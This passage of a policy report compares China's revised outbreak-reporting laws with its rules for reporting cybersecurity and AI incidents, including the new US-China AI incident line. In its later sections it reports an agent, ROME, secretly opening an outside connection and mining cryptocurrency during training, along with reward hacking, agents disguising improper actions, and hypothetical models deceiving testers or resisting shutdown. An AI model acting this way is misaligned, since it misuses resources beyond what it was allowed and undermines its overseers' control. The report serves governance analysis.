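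The infectious disease law took longest to revise. The National Health Commission published a draft revision in October 2020 that already banned interference with reporting and protected people who lawfully reported a disease. The government had therefore drafted a response to the treatment of Wuhan's doctors within ten months of Li Wenliang's reprimand, but that response took almost five more years to come into force. The Standing Committee first considered a bill in October 2023. Wang Hesheng, the head of the new administration, presented it and told legislators that the pandemic had exposed weaknesses in monitoring and early warning. The committee passed the law on 30 April 2025.

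Yang doubts that the leadership had lost interest, because the revision stayed on the legislative agenda year after year. He thinks officials could not settle the text while the policy it was meant to regulate kept changing. The leaders were also preoccupied with zero-COVID and the 2022 Party Congress, and the government had little wish to examine its early mistakes while it was celebrating its success against the virus.

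The bill's drafts support the first part of this explanation. Changhao (2025), in *April 2025*, a newsletter on China's legislature, notes that the October 2023 bill would have written health codes, travel codes and mass testing into law, but legislators later deleted all three. A law passed in 2021 would probably have made those measures permanent.

Yang also suggests that China slowed the final votes to keep its law in line with the WHO's pandemic agreement, which negotiators finished on 16 April 2025. The evidence is mostly the timing, and the resulting law contains very little about other countries.

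### The revised infectious disease law

The NPC Standing Committee's *Law on the Prevention and Treatment of Infectious Diseases* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. Under the old law, a new disease did not trigger a response until the authorities had classified it. Article 3 now covers sudden outbreaks of unknown cause. The 2003 emergency regulation already covered them, but a regulation ranks below a law.

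Article 45 gives hospitals, CDCs, blood banks and their staff two hours to enter certain findings in the direct reporting system. These include any confirmed or suspected case of plague or cholera, any new disease or sudden outbreak of unknown cause, and any outbreak of another infectious disease. The limit is 24 hours for single cases of most other listed diseases.

Under article 49, the CDC that receives an urgent report has two more hours to verify it and inform the local health and disease control departments, as well as the CDC above it. The disease control department must then immediately tell its own government, the departments one level up and the national authorities. The national authorities should therefore learn of a strange pneumonia about four hours after a hospital recognises it.

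The 2003 regulation allowed about the same time for reporting. But online reporting is now a legal duty, whereas in 2020 the two-hour standard for unknown diseases was not binding. Hospitals in Wuhan failed to use the network for days, so the length of the limit was not the main problem. Article 44 may matter more in the long run. It requires the government to build a system that collects diagnoses and laboratory results automatically from hospital computers, so that reporting no longer depends on someone deciding to enter a case. A doctor would still have to order the right test, and someone would still have to notice the pattern.

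Article 50 forbids any organisation or person from interfering with a report. A hospital that breaks the reporting rules faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and can lose its licence, and in serious cases the responsible staff can be suspended from practice. When a local government conceals an outbreak, the government above it orders a correction, issues a criticism and, if the case is serious, disciplines the responsible officials.

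Enforcement is the weak point, because the officials who penalise a hospital for not reporting usually work for the local government. Article 98 lets anyone bypass them by reporting a violation to a higher authority. That authority must investigate and keep the informant's identity confidential, but the informant has to trust it to do so.

The rules on public disclosure have changed more. Under article 57, disease control departments down to county level must regularly publish figures for their own areas. During an outbreak, they must promptly publish the disease's name, how far it has spread, and the numbers of confirmed cases, suspected cases and deaths. Once an outbreak crosses a provincial border, the national administration must publish the same information. County and city governments can also issue early warnings, a power the old infectious disease law reserved for national and provincial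 authorities.

A city can no longer say that it lacks permission to publish, as Wuhan's mayor did, but it can still delay and say it is being careful. This is because "promptly" has no deadline in hours or days, and the national administration writes the detailed rules on publication.

Article 65 also lets a county impose the strictest disease controls on a new or unexplained disease and inform the level above at the same time. Previously, only the State Council could make that decision. But higher-level governments must adjust or cancel measures they consider inappropriate, so a province can still overrule a county that acts early.

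International notification has changed least. *China's revised infectious diseases law* (Zhang, Li and van den Dool, 2025) describes the revision in its subtitle as a step towards stronger global preparedness. Better detection inside China would help other countries, but the law only encourages international exchange and cooperation. It sets no time limit for telling the WHO. The duty to do so still comes from the International Health Regulations, which were already in force in 2020.

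### The emergency response law

The Public Health Emergency Response Law passed on 12 September 2025 and took effect on 1 November. It also covers mass poisonings and clusters of unexplained illness, and it repeats the two-hour limit, the ban on interference and the protection for false alarms. Hospitals must report emergencies that may occur as well as those that have occurred, which gives them less room to wait until they are certain.

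It also requires testing companies to report to the local CDC within two hours. This closes a gap that mattered in Wuhan, where commercial laboratories were among the first to find the virus.

A county government must report an emergency to the level above it and may, "if necessary", report directly to a higher one, according to Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025). Honest county leaders could use this to bypass nervous city officials. But they would be going over the heads of the people who decide their promotions, and the law doesn't require them to do so.

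The law places emergency work under the leadership of Party committees. It also requires governments to correct false or incomplete information that could affect social stability. An official can follow this rule by publishing accurate figures to stop a rumour, but he can also believe he is following it when he denies a rumour that later proves true.

### Hotlines, drug sales and rewards

The disease control administration has added more detailed rules. Its measures on early warning, issued in July 2025, let CDCs advise the public about health risks without waiting for the government to declare a formal warning. In January 2020, the China CDC had no authority to warn the public.

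The surveillance measures of 28 December 2025 widen the search for early signs of an outbreak. Hospitals must track unexplained diseases and the number of patients with fever, and report anything unusual to the local CDC. Health authorities must also monitor online discussion and online medicine sales. A run on fever medicine could reveal an outbreak that no hospital has reported. Guangzhou had a similar rush in February 2003, when residents emptied pharmacies. But authorities can also use online monitoring to identify the person who raised the alarm, as happened to Li.

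The same measures call for extra surveillance, based on a risk assessment, when a place hosts a major event. If officials apply this to political meetings, doctors and CDCs will look harder for disease during the weeks when local leaders least want to find it.

In November 2025 the administration told provinces to improve the hotlines, websites and WeChat accounts through which the public can report signs of an outbreak. *2025年我国传染病疫情公众线索感知工作情况调查分析*, based on a China CDC survey of 3,259 local and national centres in early 2025, found that more than 81 percent of areas had a CDC telephone line that could take such reports. But at most centres, reports of possible outbreaks made up 0 percent of the calls in an average month of 2024. Nearly 93 percent of the enquiry lines kept their records on paper, and only about a tenth of centres planned to connect theirs to the provincial warning system.

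The survey predates the new instructions, so it describes conditions before the reform. It also shows that a right to report achieves little by itself, since the 2003 regulation had already given the public that right.

China then introduced rewards for early reporting on 9 February 2026. According to 国家传染病医学中心 (2026), the national medical centre for infectious diseases, a health worker who is first to detect or report a major outbreak can receive up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and preference for professional honours. The national authorities will also publicly commend places that detect outbreaks early, which makes this the first of these measures to give local leaders some credit for bad news. However, local authorities announce and pay the individual rewards, so a city would have to publicly reward the doctor who exposed its outbreak.

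Other rules add detail. GMT8 Press' *The National Health Commission issued new regulations to strengthen requirements for reporting* (2026) describes a January regulation on new and unexplained diseases, and in April the China CDC issued reporting rules for individual diseases.

### The Wuhan outbreak under the new rules

If the events of December 2019 and January 2020 happened again, the two laws would apply to them roughly as follows:

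| Event in Wuhan | Rule now in force | Legal position today |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December: a genomics company finds a SARS-like virus and telephones the hospital | Testing companies must tell the local CDC within two hours | Illegal to tell only the hospital |
| Late December: hospitals do not enter the cases in the direct reporting system | Hospitals must enter them within two hours | Illegal |
| 30 December: the city health commission forbids staff to release information | The ban on interference covers reports to the authorities | Probably legal |
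| 3 January: the National Health Commission bans unauthorised publication | Neither law forbids such an order | Probably legal |
| 6–10 January: the city publishes no case totals | Local authorities must publish promptly during an outbreak | Illegal, but with no fixed deadline |
| Early January: the city counts only patients with a link to the market | National authorities set the diagnostic standards | Illegal once a national standard exists |
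| From 8 January: officials hide infections among medical staff from experts sent by Beijing | People under investigation must give true information | Illegal |
| 11 January: a hospital rewords a nurse's diagnosis | Hospitals must not conceal or falsify cases | Illegal |
| 14–20 January: Beijing prepares for a pandemic without telling the public | The national administration must publish once an outbreak crosses provinces | Illegal only if officials accept that a second province has cases |

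Officials in Wuhan committed several of these acts in 2020 even though the 2003 regulation already made them illegal. The main additions are a binding duty to report online, a duty for local authorities to publish, and protection for people who raise a false alarm.

The case definition would still be a problem in the first days of an outbreak. The revised law defines patients and suspected patients by national diagnostic standards, so a city could not lawfully add its own condition the way Wuhan did. But before a national standard exists, hospitals must rely on the broader duty to report an unexplained disease, and local experts can still argue about what counts as one. In 2020, there was no national standard until 16 January.

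The last row of the table shows how much the duty to publish depends on what officials choose to recognise. If Beijing had accepted the Shenzhen family's cases, which were confirmed by 12 January, the new law would have required it to inform the public more than a week before Zhong Nanshan did.

### Would the safe harbour protect Li Wenliang?

Under Article 51 of the infectious disease law, a person who reports a suspected outbreak bears no legal liability if an investigation rules it out. The emergency law has almost the same provision. Neither law requires the person to check the facts first, which is generous given that the official inquiry criticised Li for forwarding information he had not verified.

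But the protection applies to reports, and the two laws specify who receives them. Under one, someone who suspects an infectious disease is to tell a nearby CDC, hospital or disease control department. Under the other, the emergency law, the report goes to the local government, the responsible department or a CDC. Li wrote to a group chat of classmates, and although some were doctors, he was not asking them to investigate. His messages would almost certainly not count as lawful reporting.

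Li would not necessarily have broken the infectious disease law either. It fines people up to 1,000 yuan for *deliberately* making up or spreading false information about an outbreak. Li believed what he wrote, and the laboratory report supported him. But both laws leave the police free to use the public security law, as they did against him.

The surveillance measures make his position worse. Article 19 forbids institutions and individuals from leaking information about an outbreak. A doctor who sends friends an unpublished test result appears to break this rule, even if the result is accurate. The measures set no penalty of their own for a leak, but a hospital or police station could cite the article to show that the doctor had done wrong.

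If Li had telephoned the Wuhan CDC with the same information, including the mistaken word SARS, the safe harbour would have covered him. Chinese law now protects an honest mistake in a report to the authorities but not in a warning to other people. It would not protect Jiang Yanyong's 2003 letter to two television stations either.

Ai Fen's case is harder to judge. The ban on interference should protect her initial alert to the responsible departments in her hospital. But the hospital could still reprimand her for the photograph she then shared with colleagues. The safe harbour removes legal liability, and it is doubtful whether that covers a reprimand from an employer. She would have a stronger case against the order not to inform her own staff, because Article 54 requires a hospital that has received official notice of an outbreak to tell the staff concerned.

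### The death count after zero-COVID

The end of zero-COVID is evidence about national disclosure in particular, because by then nobody could hide the outbreak itself. The government dropped most of its restrictions on 7 December 2022, and the virus spread through a population that had mostly never been infected. Over the next month, China officially reported only a few dozen deaths, counting just those from pneumonia or respiratory failure caused by the virus. The National Health Commission stopped publishing its daily figures on 25 December.

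In early January 2023 Michael Ryan of the WHO publicly called this definition too narrow. On 14 January the commission announced that 59,938 people with COVID-19 had died in hospital since 8 December. Respiratory failure killed 5,503 of them, and the rest also had other illnesses.

The new total still left out everyone who had died at home. Xiao and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2023) estimated that 1.87 million more people over 30 died in December and January than expected. They based this national estimate on obituaries at three Chinese universities and on internet searches. Because the university group was small and unusual, the estimate ranged from 710,000 to 4.43 million. Even the lowest figure is about 12 times the official hospital total, although the two cover slightly different periods.

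Part of the gap comes from the way China has long counted deaths. In January 2026, according to the National Medical Center for Infectious Diseases (国家传染病医学中心), doctors reported 1.62 million cases of Class C diseases, with influenza the most common, and only three deaths. Influenza must have killed far more people than that, and no one had much reason to hide those deaths, so a narrow count can be the result of habit rather than a cover-up.

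Habit does not explain why Zhejiang province in 2023 removed figures it had published showing that first-quarter cremations had risen by more than 70 percent in a year. The commission also released its larger total only after weeks of criticism at home and abroad, much as the government corrected Beijing's SARS figures in April 2003.

Since then the China CDC has published COVID-19 figures every month. For January 2026 it reported 17,916 new confirmed cases and one death. The patient who died also had another illness, so the count no longer excludes such patients. But these are routine figures for a disease that no longer alarms people. The new law requires authorities to publish the number of deaths in an outbreak, but it doesn't define which deaths count, and the agencies that chose the narrow definition in 2022 would help choose the next one.

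### Dali Yang's verdict

Yang gives a "qualified yes" to whether China would handle the next new disease better. He expects signs of an outbreak to be harder to confine to one hospital or city, because they can now reach the authorities by several routes. The government can act before it knows the cause, and the emergency law gives officials a firmer basis for reporting to higher authorities and taking command. Preparation has also improved. The 2019 exercises rehearsed diseases arriving from abroad, whereas in 2024 the administration told local authorities to prioritise clusters of unexplained pneumonia.

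Yang expects China to do better in the middle and later phases of an outbreak than in the first days. The reforms strengthened the Party-state without giving health experts any independence from it, so medical judgement still passes through officials who worry about stability and their careers. The laws forbid concealment, but Yang doubts that they can remove the reasons for it, and he warns that "bad news may remain costly to transmit".

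The text of the laws supports his caution. Article 10 lets the national administration lead the professional work of local CDCs, which is a real gain for Beijing. But local governments are still responsible for funding disease control in their areas, and reporting still follows territorial management.

Yang's verdict is also a prediction, because he names no outbreak that has tested the laws. An outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease, infected thousands of people in Guangdong in 2025, but it began in July, before either law was in force, and doctors already knew the disease. In August 2026 the National Medical Center for Infectious Diseases (国家传染病医学中心) listed China's first reported human case of H1N2v, an influenza virus that normally infects pigs. That suggests laboratories can identify an unusual virus and the authorities will announce it. But a single case of a known type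 of flu does not threaten any official's career, and an outbreak that officials had hidden would not appear in any bulletin. A real test would be a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in a large city, found shortly before the city's two sessions.

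## What must a Chinese AI developer report today?

Chinese hospitals must now report unexplained pneumonia within two hours. No rule in force in late 2026 gives AI developers a comparable duty to report a model that behaves dangerously. General cybersecurity rules require them to tell the authorities about serious damage to computer systems or data, and about security flaws in their products. Their duties to inform the public are much weaker, and they have no duty to inform other countries.

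### Reporting an incident to the authorities

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, set out the most detailed duties in its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which it issued in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. The measures add the detail that determines whether and when a company has to report. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), they create no new substantive obligations, because the Cybersecurity Law and two data laws already required companies to report incidents.

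China's cybersecurity incident reporting rules apply to every "network operator" in the country. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* explains that a network can be almost any system of computers that stores or processes information. A network's operator is whoever owns it, manages it or provides services through it. An AI developer that trains models on its own servers therefore counts as an operator even before it releases anything.

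An incident does not have to involve an attack. Software defects, hardware failures and human error all count if they damage a network, an information system, or the data and applications in it, and this in turn harms the country, society or the economy. The measures sort incidents into four levels. Samuel Yang (2025), in *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, lists the thresholds, which include these:

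| Level | People whose transport or utilities fail | People whose personal data leaks | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Over 10 million | 100 million or more | Over 100 million yuan |
| Major | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan |
| Relatively large | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan (about $700,000) |
| General | Below these figures | Below these figures | Below these figures |

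An incident needs to meet only one threshold. The top three levels also cover other threats of similar gravity, so a company or regulator could classify an unusual AI failure under one of them.

Law firms disagree about whether companies must report general incidents. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* says the deadlines apply to incidents of every level. Zhong Lun and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) both say the duty starts at "relatively large" incidents. The text of the measures supports Zhong Lun and Morgan Lewis. In the full translation, China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an operator first grades the incident and then reports it if it falls into one of the top three levels. The official reporting website also offers only those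 three levels. Samuel Yang still suggests that cautious companies may want to report general incidents until the CAC clarifies the point.

Some accounts also get the shortest deadline wrong. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* gives all operators one hour, and only 30 minutes in the most critical cases. The CAC settled the matter in *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), its answers to reporters' questions. The half-hour limit binds the regulator that receives a report, and the company's own deadline depends on what kind of organisation it is:

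| Operator | First report | Onward report of a major or particularly major incident |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | To its sector's regulator and the police within 1 hour | To the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central Party or government body, or its affiliate | To its own cyberspace office within 2 hours | To the CAC within 1 hour |
| Any other operator | To the provincial cyberspace office within 4 hours | To the CAC within 1 hour |

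Most AI developers probably belong in the last row. If a power company used a developer's model to run part of the grid, the power company would have one hour to report a failure. Beijing should hear of a major incident at an ordinary company within five hours of its discovery. For a relatively large incident, the CAC's answers set no deadline for the provincial office to tell Beijing.

These times depend on the company grading the incident honestly. In Wuhan, officials kept patients out of the count by choosing a narrow case definition. Under the measures, the company applies the thresholds to its own incident, and if it puts its losses at 4.9 million yuan instead of 5.1 million, it has no duty to report the incident.

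A company that does not yet know the cause of an incident can limit its first report to its name, the systems affected, what happened and how it has responded. Sources differ on when the rest is due. China Law Library translates the limit as 24 hours, Zhong Lun and Samuel Yang describe it as "timely", and the official online form allows 72 hours. The company must submit a full analysis within 30 days of the end of the incident. Much of the required information concerns attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploited, so it would be of little use in describing a model that misbehaved without outside interference.

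### Penalties, leniency and informants

The measures set no fines of their own. Under the Cybersecurity Law, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a company that fails to report an incident receives a warning and may be fined 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 500,000 yuan if the company refuses to correct the failure or if harm follows, and to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in the most serious cases, such as when critical infrastructure loses its main functions. In those cases, managers and staff who were directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan each.

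Law firms often cite a higher maximum fine of 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue. That maximum comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, so it would apply only to an AI failure that involved personal data.

If a company conceals a problem or reports it late, incompletely or falsely, and this leads to serious harm, the company and the people responsible face heavier penalties. As with outbreaks, this leaves a company with some reason to gamble that a problem will stay small.

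Prompt reporting can reduce or remove the penalty. According to Zhong Lun, the company must also have taken reasonable protective measures beforehand, followed its emergency plan and effectively reduced the harm. Regulators decide case by case, so a company cannot be sure of leniency when it reports. The provision applies to incidents that really happened, unlike the safe harbour in health law, which protects people whose alarm proves false.

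Employees can go to the authorities themselves. The Cybersecurity Law gives anyone the right to report acts that endanger cybersecurity, and requires the authorities to keep the informant's identity secret. The CAC accepts reports from individuals through a hotline (12387), a website and a WeChat programme. An engineer whose managers had graded an incident too low could use any of these, but the right does not cover reports to journalists.

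### Which AI failures count as incidents

The measures do not mention AI failures as a category, so whether a developer must report one depends on the general definition and thresholds. Applied to some plausible cases, they give these results:

| AI failure | Would the developer have to report it as an incident? |
|---|---|
| An agent managing a city's heating cuts off 200,000 people | Yes, if the developer runs the system; otherwise the heating company must |
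| An agent corrupts business data on its developer's cloud service, causing losses of 6 million yuan | Yes |
| Thieves copy an unreleased model | Only if the loss or the threat to national security is large enough |
| An agent misuses its developer's own servers during training, at little cost | Probably not |
| A chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon | Probably not |
| A model deceives its testers or resists being switched off in a laboratory | No |

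An "agent" here is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, for example by writing and running programs. In the first two cases, a software defect is enough to qualify, even without a break-in.

The chatbot could do far more harm than either, but the network it runs on would be undamaged and its data intact. Regulators might stretch the catch-all category to cover this case. The laboratory case fits the rules even less well, because nothing has yet gone wrong outside the lab. But a report would be most useful then, since the authorities would still have time to act. China's public health emergency law of 2025 requires hospitals to report emergencies that *may* occur, whereas the cybersecurity measures require reports only after damage has occurred.

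Other laws cover some of what the measures miss. Under the Cybersecurity Law, if a cybersecurity incident causes an industrial accident or a public emergency, the laws on work safety and emergency response also apply. Some industries have their own rules. *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, an emergency plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, covers the tampering, destruction, leaking or illegal use of data in the industries the ministry supervises. It also has four levels of severity, and it allows the ministry to set different rules for handling data incidents during "major events".

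### Flaws that have not yet caused harm

Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law applies even before a danger has caused damage. A company that discovers "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in its network products or services must immediately fix them, inform users and report to the authorities. A company that fails to do so is fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to comply or harm results, and more if the consequences are severe.

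The phrase "other risks" could be read broadly to include a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon. But the duty covers products and services, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to a model still in the laboratory. The duty is also to report "in accordance with regulations", and the main regulation deals with flaws in ordinary hardware and software.

That regulation covers security vulnerabilities in network products and took effect on 1 September 2021. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a system. A company that finds one in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Nobody may normally publish a vulnerability before the product's maker has issued a fix, or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. While the state is hosting a major event, publishing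 a vulnerability also requires the consent of the Ministry of Public Security.

It makes sense to keep a vulnerability quiet at first, because publishing it shows attackers where to look. Security researchers outside China also usually give the maker time to prepare a fix. The Chinese rules differ in requiring that the state be told within two days and in restricting publication during major events. If officials count the two sessions as a major event, security researchers would need police permission to publish a warning while the congress meets. The rules would then put in writing the caution that officials and editors otherwise show without being told to.

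### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

The best-known case under these rules began less than three months after they took effect. On 24 November 2021, the security team of Alibaba Cloud, China's largest cloud computing company, told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw in Log4j. Log4j is a free tool that programs all over the world use to record their activity. The flaw let attackers take control of a computer by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

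The ministry learned of the flaw from another source on 9 December, when it was already becoming public. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. Alibaba Cloud said that it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and had failed to share the information in time.

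The ministry objected that Alibaba Cloud had not told the government promptly, though people often describe this as a punishment for telling foreigners first. The rules allowed the company to tell Apache, because Apache made the product. It is doubtful whether the company broke the two-day rule, which requires companies to report flaws in their own products but only encourages them to report flaws in other people's. The ministry avoided that question by withdrawing a partnership, which did not require it to prove an offence.

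The sanction was mild, with no fine or closure, but it publicly embarrassed Alibaba Cloud, which had done what security researchers anywhere would regard as responsible. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should tell the ministry first, or at least at the same time. This strengthens upward reporting, but it may also slow warnings to other countries if a company waits for the ministry's view before contacting a foreign developer.

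Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds a way to make a widely used American model ignore its safety training. It is unclear whether the vulnerability rules cover such a discovery. If they do, the laboratory is allowed to tell the American developer, but until the information is public, it must not tell a foreign government's AI safety institute or other foreign companies whose models probably have the same weakness.

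### Rules and plans written for AI

The Cybersecurity Law first mentioned AI in amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime*. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision, but it requires nothing of developers. The national emergency plan, which the State Council revised in February 2025, also requires nothing of them. It includes AI among the risks that the authorities should prepare for, but it assigns work to government departments and sets no thresholds or deadlines for a company whose model fails.

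China has a reporting duty specific to AI, but it concerns illegal content. The country's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that finds its service producing such content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Illegal content includes political material that the government bans and instructions for crimes. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover models that a company is still developing or uses internally.

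Regulators still focus on services that people use. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by labelling requirements for AI-generated content and sector-specific rules. New rules on AI companions and similar services, which include special protection for children, took effect on 15 July.

Officials are nevertheless aware of larger dangers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers preparing for some of the risks that American researchers have warned about. *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) reports that the country's AI regulator drew attention in September 2026 to loss of human control and to the combination of AI with biology. That month, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the third version of its AI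 Safety Governance Framework, which it first issued in 2024. The framework tells developers what risks the authorities expect them to manage, but it is guidance, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

Binding rules may come in a general AI law, and several groups of legal scholars have published drafts of one. One group, based at Nanjing University, proposed a short law of principles that would leave the details to later regulations, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. If legislators followed that model, the definition of a reportable AI incident would probably have to wait for those regulations.

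In early November 2026 the government was also planning legislation and safety standards for AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, found no text or timetable. Standards that cover development could close the gap for laboratory tests if they required developers to report dangerous results.

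### Government and military projects

Under the final articles of the incident reporting measures, other rules govern any incident involving state secrets, which can include matters of defence, science and technology. The Cybersecurity Law makes the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, responsible for protecting military networks. A developer that builds a model for the army may therefore have to report a failure to its military client and keep it from the provincial cyberspace office.

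An army laboratory can report a failure in a secret system to its own commanders, but civilian regulators may hear nothing about it, as happened with the army's SARS patients in 2003. The infectious diseases law has since linked military and civilian reporting. The incident reporting measures contain no similar link between secret and civilian systems, even though a fault in a military model could also exist in the civilian model it came from.

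Other governments, like China's, rarely announce their military failures. Secrecy is a greater problem where the law also covers civilian research and officials have wide discretion to apply it.

### What the public hears

A company must inform its users about a security flaw in its product or a leak of their personal data. Beyond that, warning the public is the government's job. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the national cyberspace authorities publish unified warnings, and provincial departments may warn the public when risks increase. After an incident, the authorities must "promptly" release warnings relevant to the public, but the law, like the revised infectious disease law, sets no deadline in hours or days.

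Anyone else who publishes information about vulnerabilities, viruses, attacks or intrusions must comply with national regulations. Violations can bring fines of up to 1 million yuan in serious cases, and the authorities can suspend the offender's business or cancel its licence. The usual maximum fine for failing to report an incident or a flaw is 500,000 yuan, so a company unsure of its duties risks a heavier penalty by publishing too much than by reporting too little. If any of these three offences causes severe damage, the same higher fines apply to all of them.

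The law also forbids using networks to spread false information that disrupts economic or social order. An engineer who posts a warning about a dangerous model and gets part of it wrong would be in much the same position as Li Wenliang, so reporting to the 12387 hotline would be safer.

### What Chinese laboratories have disclosed

Laboratories can still describe failures in research papers, and some have done so in detail. One example is *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team linked to Alibaba on an agent called ROME. While the agent was in training, the company's firewall raised alarms about activity on the training servers. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in, but then traced the activity to the agent. Without being told to do either, it had opened a connection to a computer outside the company and used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency.

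The incident reporting measures did not require this disclosure. An agent had misused real computers, but the report described no large loss or leak of personal data, so the episode would probably have counted as a general incident. It is unknown whether Alibaba told a regulator, but it described the episode in a paper that anyone, including foreign researchers, could download.

Agents other than ROME have also misbehaved. AI Safety in China describes a wave of Chinese research in 2026 on recurring failures in agents, some of which put finishing a task ahead of safety, while others disguised improper actions as legitimate ones. In October, Wagner and Lindblad covered DeepSeek's work on reducing reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. A developer that publishes a remedy for reward hacking also acknowledges that the problem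 exists.

This is more openness than the authorities allowed laboratories studying the new virus in January 2020. But research papers are a poor substitute for incident reports, because the developer chooses which failures to describe and when, often after it has found a solution. A paper about an interesting problem can also improve its reputation, so the published cases cannot show how a company would treat a failure that had injured someone or embarrassed the government.

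Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so outside researchers, including foreign ones, can test them for dangerous abilities without the developer's help. In August 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices in one such effort, the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, had risen severalfold. But researchers cannot learn from these tests what happened on a company's own servers or what a model did before its release.

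### The incident channel with the United States

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up an AI incident line (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written hours before the White House announcement, said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

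*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which are almost identical. Both announce "a bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American statement and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the governments also created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet by November.

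The matching wording is useful because neither government can easily deny what it agreed to. But it leaves out nearly everything the channel needs to work. It does not define an incident, specify which office in each capital will answer, set a time limit, or oblige either government to use the channel. The agreement is only one sentence long, so ChinaTechNews.com's headline comparing the channel to a nuclear hotline is premature.

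ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Those communications may be better suited to an urgent message about a military AI system, if the armed forces are willing to discuss one. For civilian failures, the closest precedent is the International Health Regulations, under which China gave the WHO its first details of the Wuhan outbreak only when asked. The AI channel lacks the regulations' 24-hour deadline and has no international body to request information.

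A developer cannot use the channel directly, so a warning would have to go through the Chinese government first. Under the reporting measures, the facts of a major cybersecurity incident should reach Beijing within hours. But no rule clearly requires a laboratory to tell the government if it finds in testing that its unreleased model can copy itself to outside computers, so the officials responsible for the channel may know nothing about the finding.

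## Would a Chinese AI program report a dangerous failure?

No rule clearly requires a Chinese company to report a dangerous test result. Whether the central government, the Chinese public or another government hears of one will therefore depend mostly on what the people who know stand to lose by speaking up, as it did during the outbreaks in Guangdong, Beijing and Wuhan. But in some ways, a dangerous result at an AI company would be harder to conceal than an epidemic in a city.

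### Earlier comparisons

Few writers have used the outbreaks as evidence about Chinese AI. The clearest example comes from Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), their article in Foreign Affairs, opens with the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, in which "authoritarian crisis bungling" worsened the effects of a simple safety failure. In Joe Webster's later *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that Chinese authorities had harassed, detained and discredited people who raised the alarm about SARS, COVID-19 and the HIV-contaminated blood of the 1990s. Potential whistleblowers in AI would therefore expect that "the backlash will be great and the impact will be small".

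They describe a loose safety culture and a public far more hopeful about AI than Americans are. This part of their argument concerns how likely accidents are, not whether anyone would report them. Kelley's statement that whistleblowers had "essentially no protections" also predates the 2025 health laws, which protect some of them.

In *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, Borelli also draws lessons for AI from the pandemic, but blames American decisions about virus research rather than Chinese reporting.

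Nobody appears to have argued explicitly that China would report an AI failure better than it reported an outbreak. The closest thing to an optimistic case is the conclusion of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, including one in which a system evades its creators' control. Such concern does not guarantee honest reporting. Xi Jinping told officials to guard against diseases like SARS two years before the outbreak in Wuhan, and disclosure was still delayed. Little has been published on either side, so any forecast of AI reporting based on the outbreaks is only an inference.

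### Reporting costs the person who knows first

Ai Fen's hospital reprimanded her for sharing a laboratory report about a virus she had no part in creating. An AI developer that reports a dangerous model is disclosing a fault in its own product, so it has more to fear. The mine owners who hid bodies after explosions they were responsible for may be a closer precedent.

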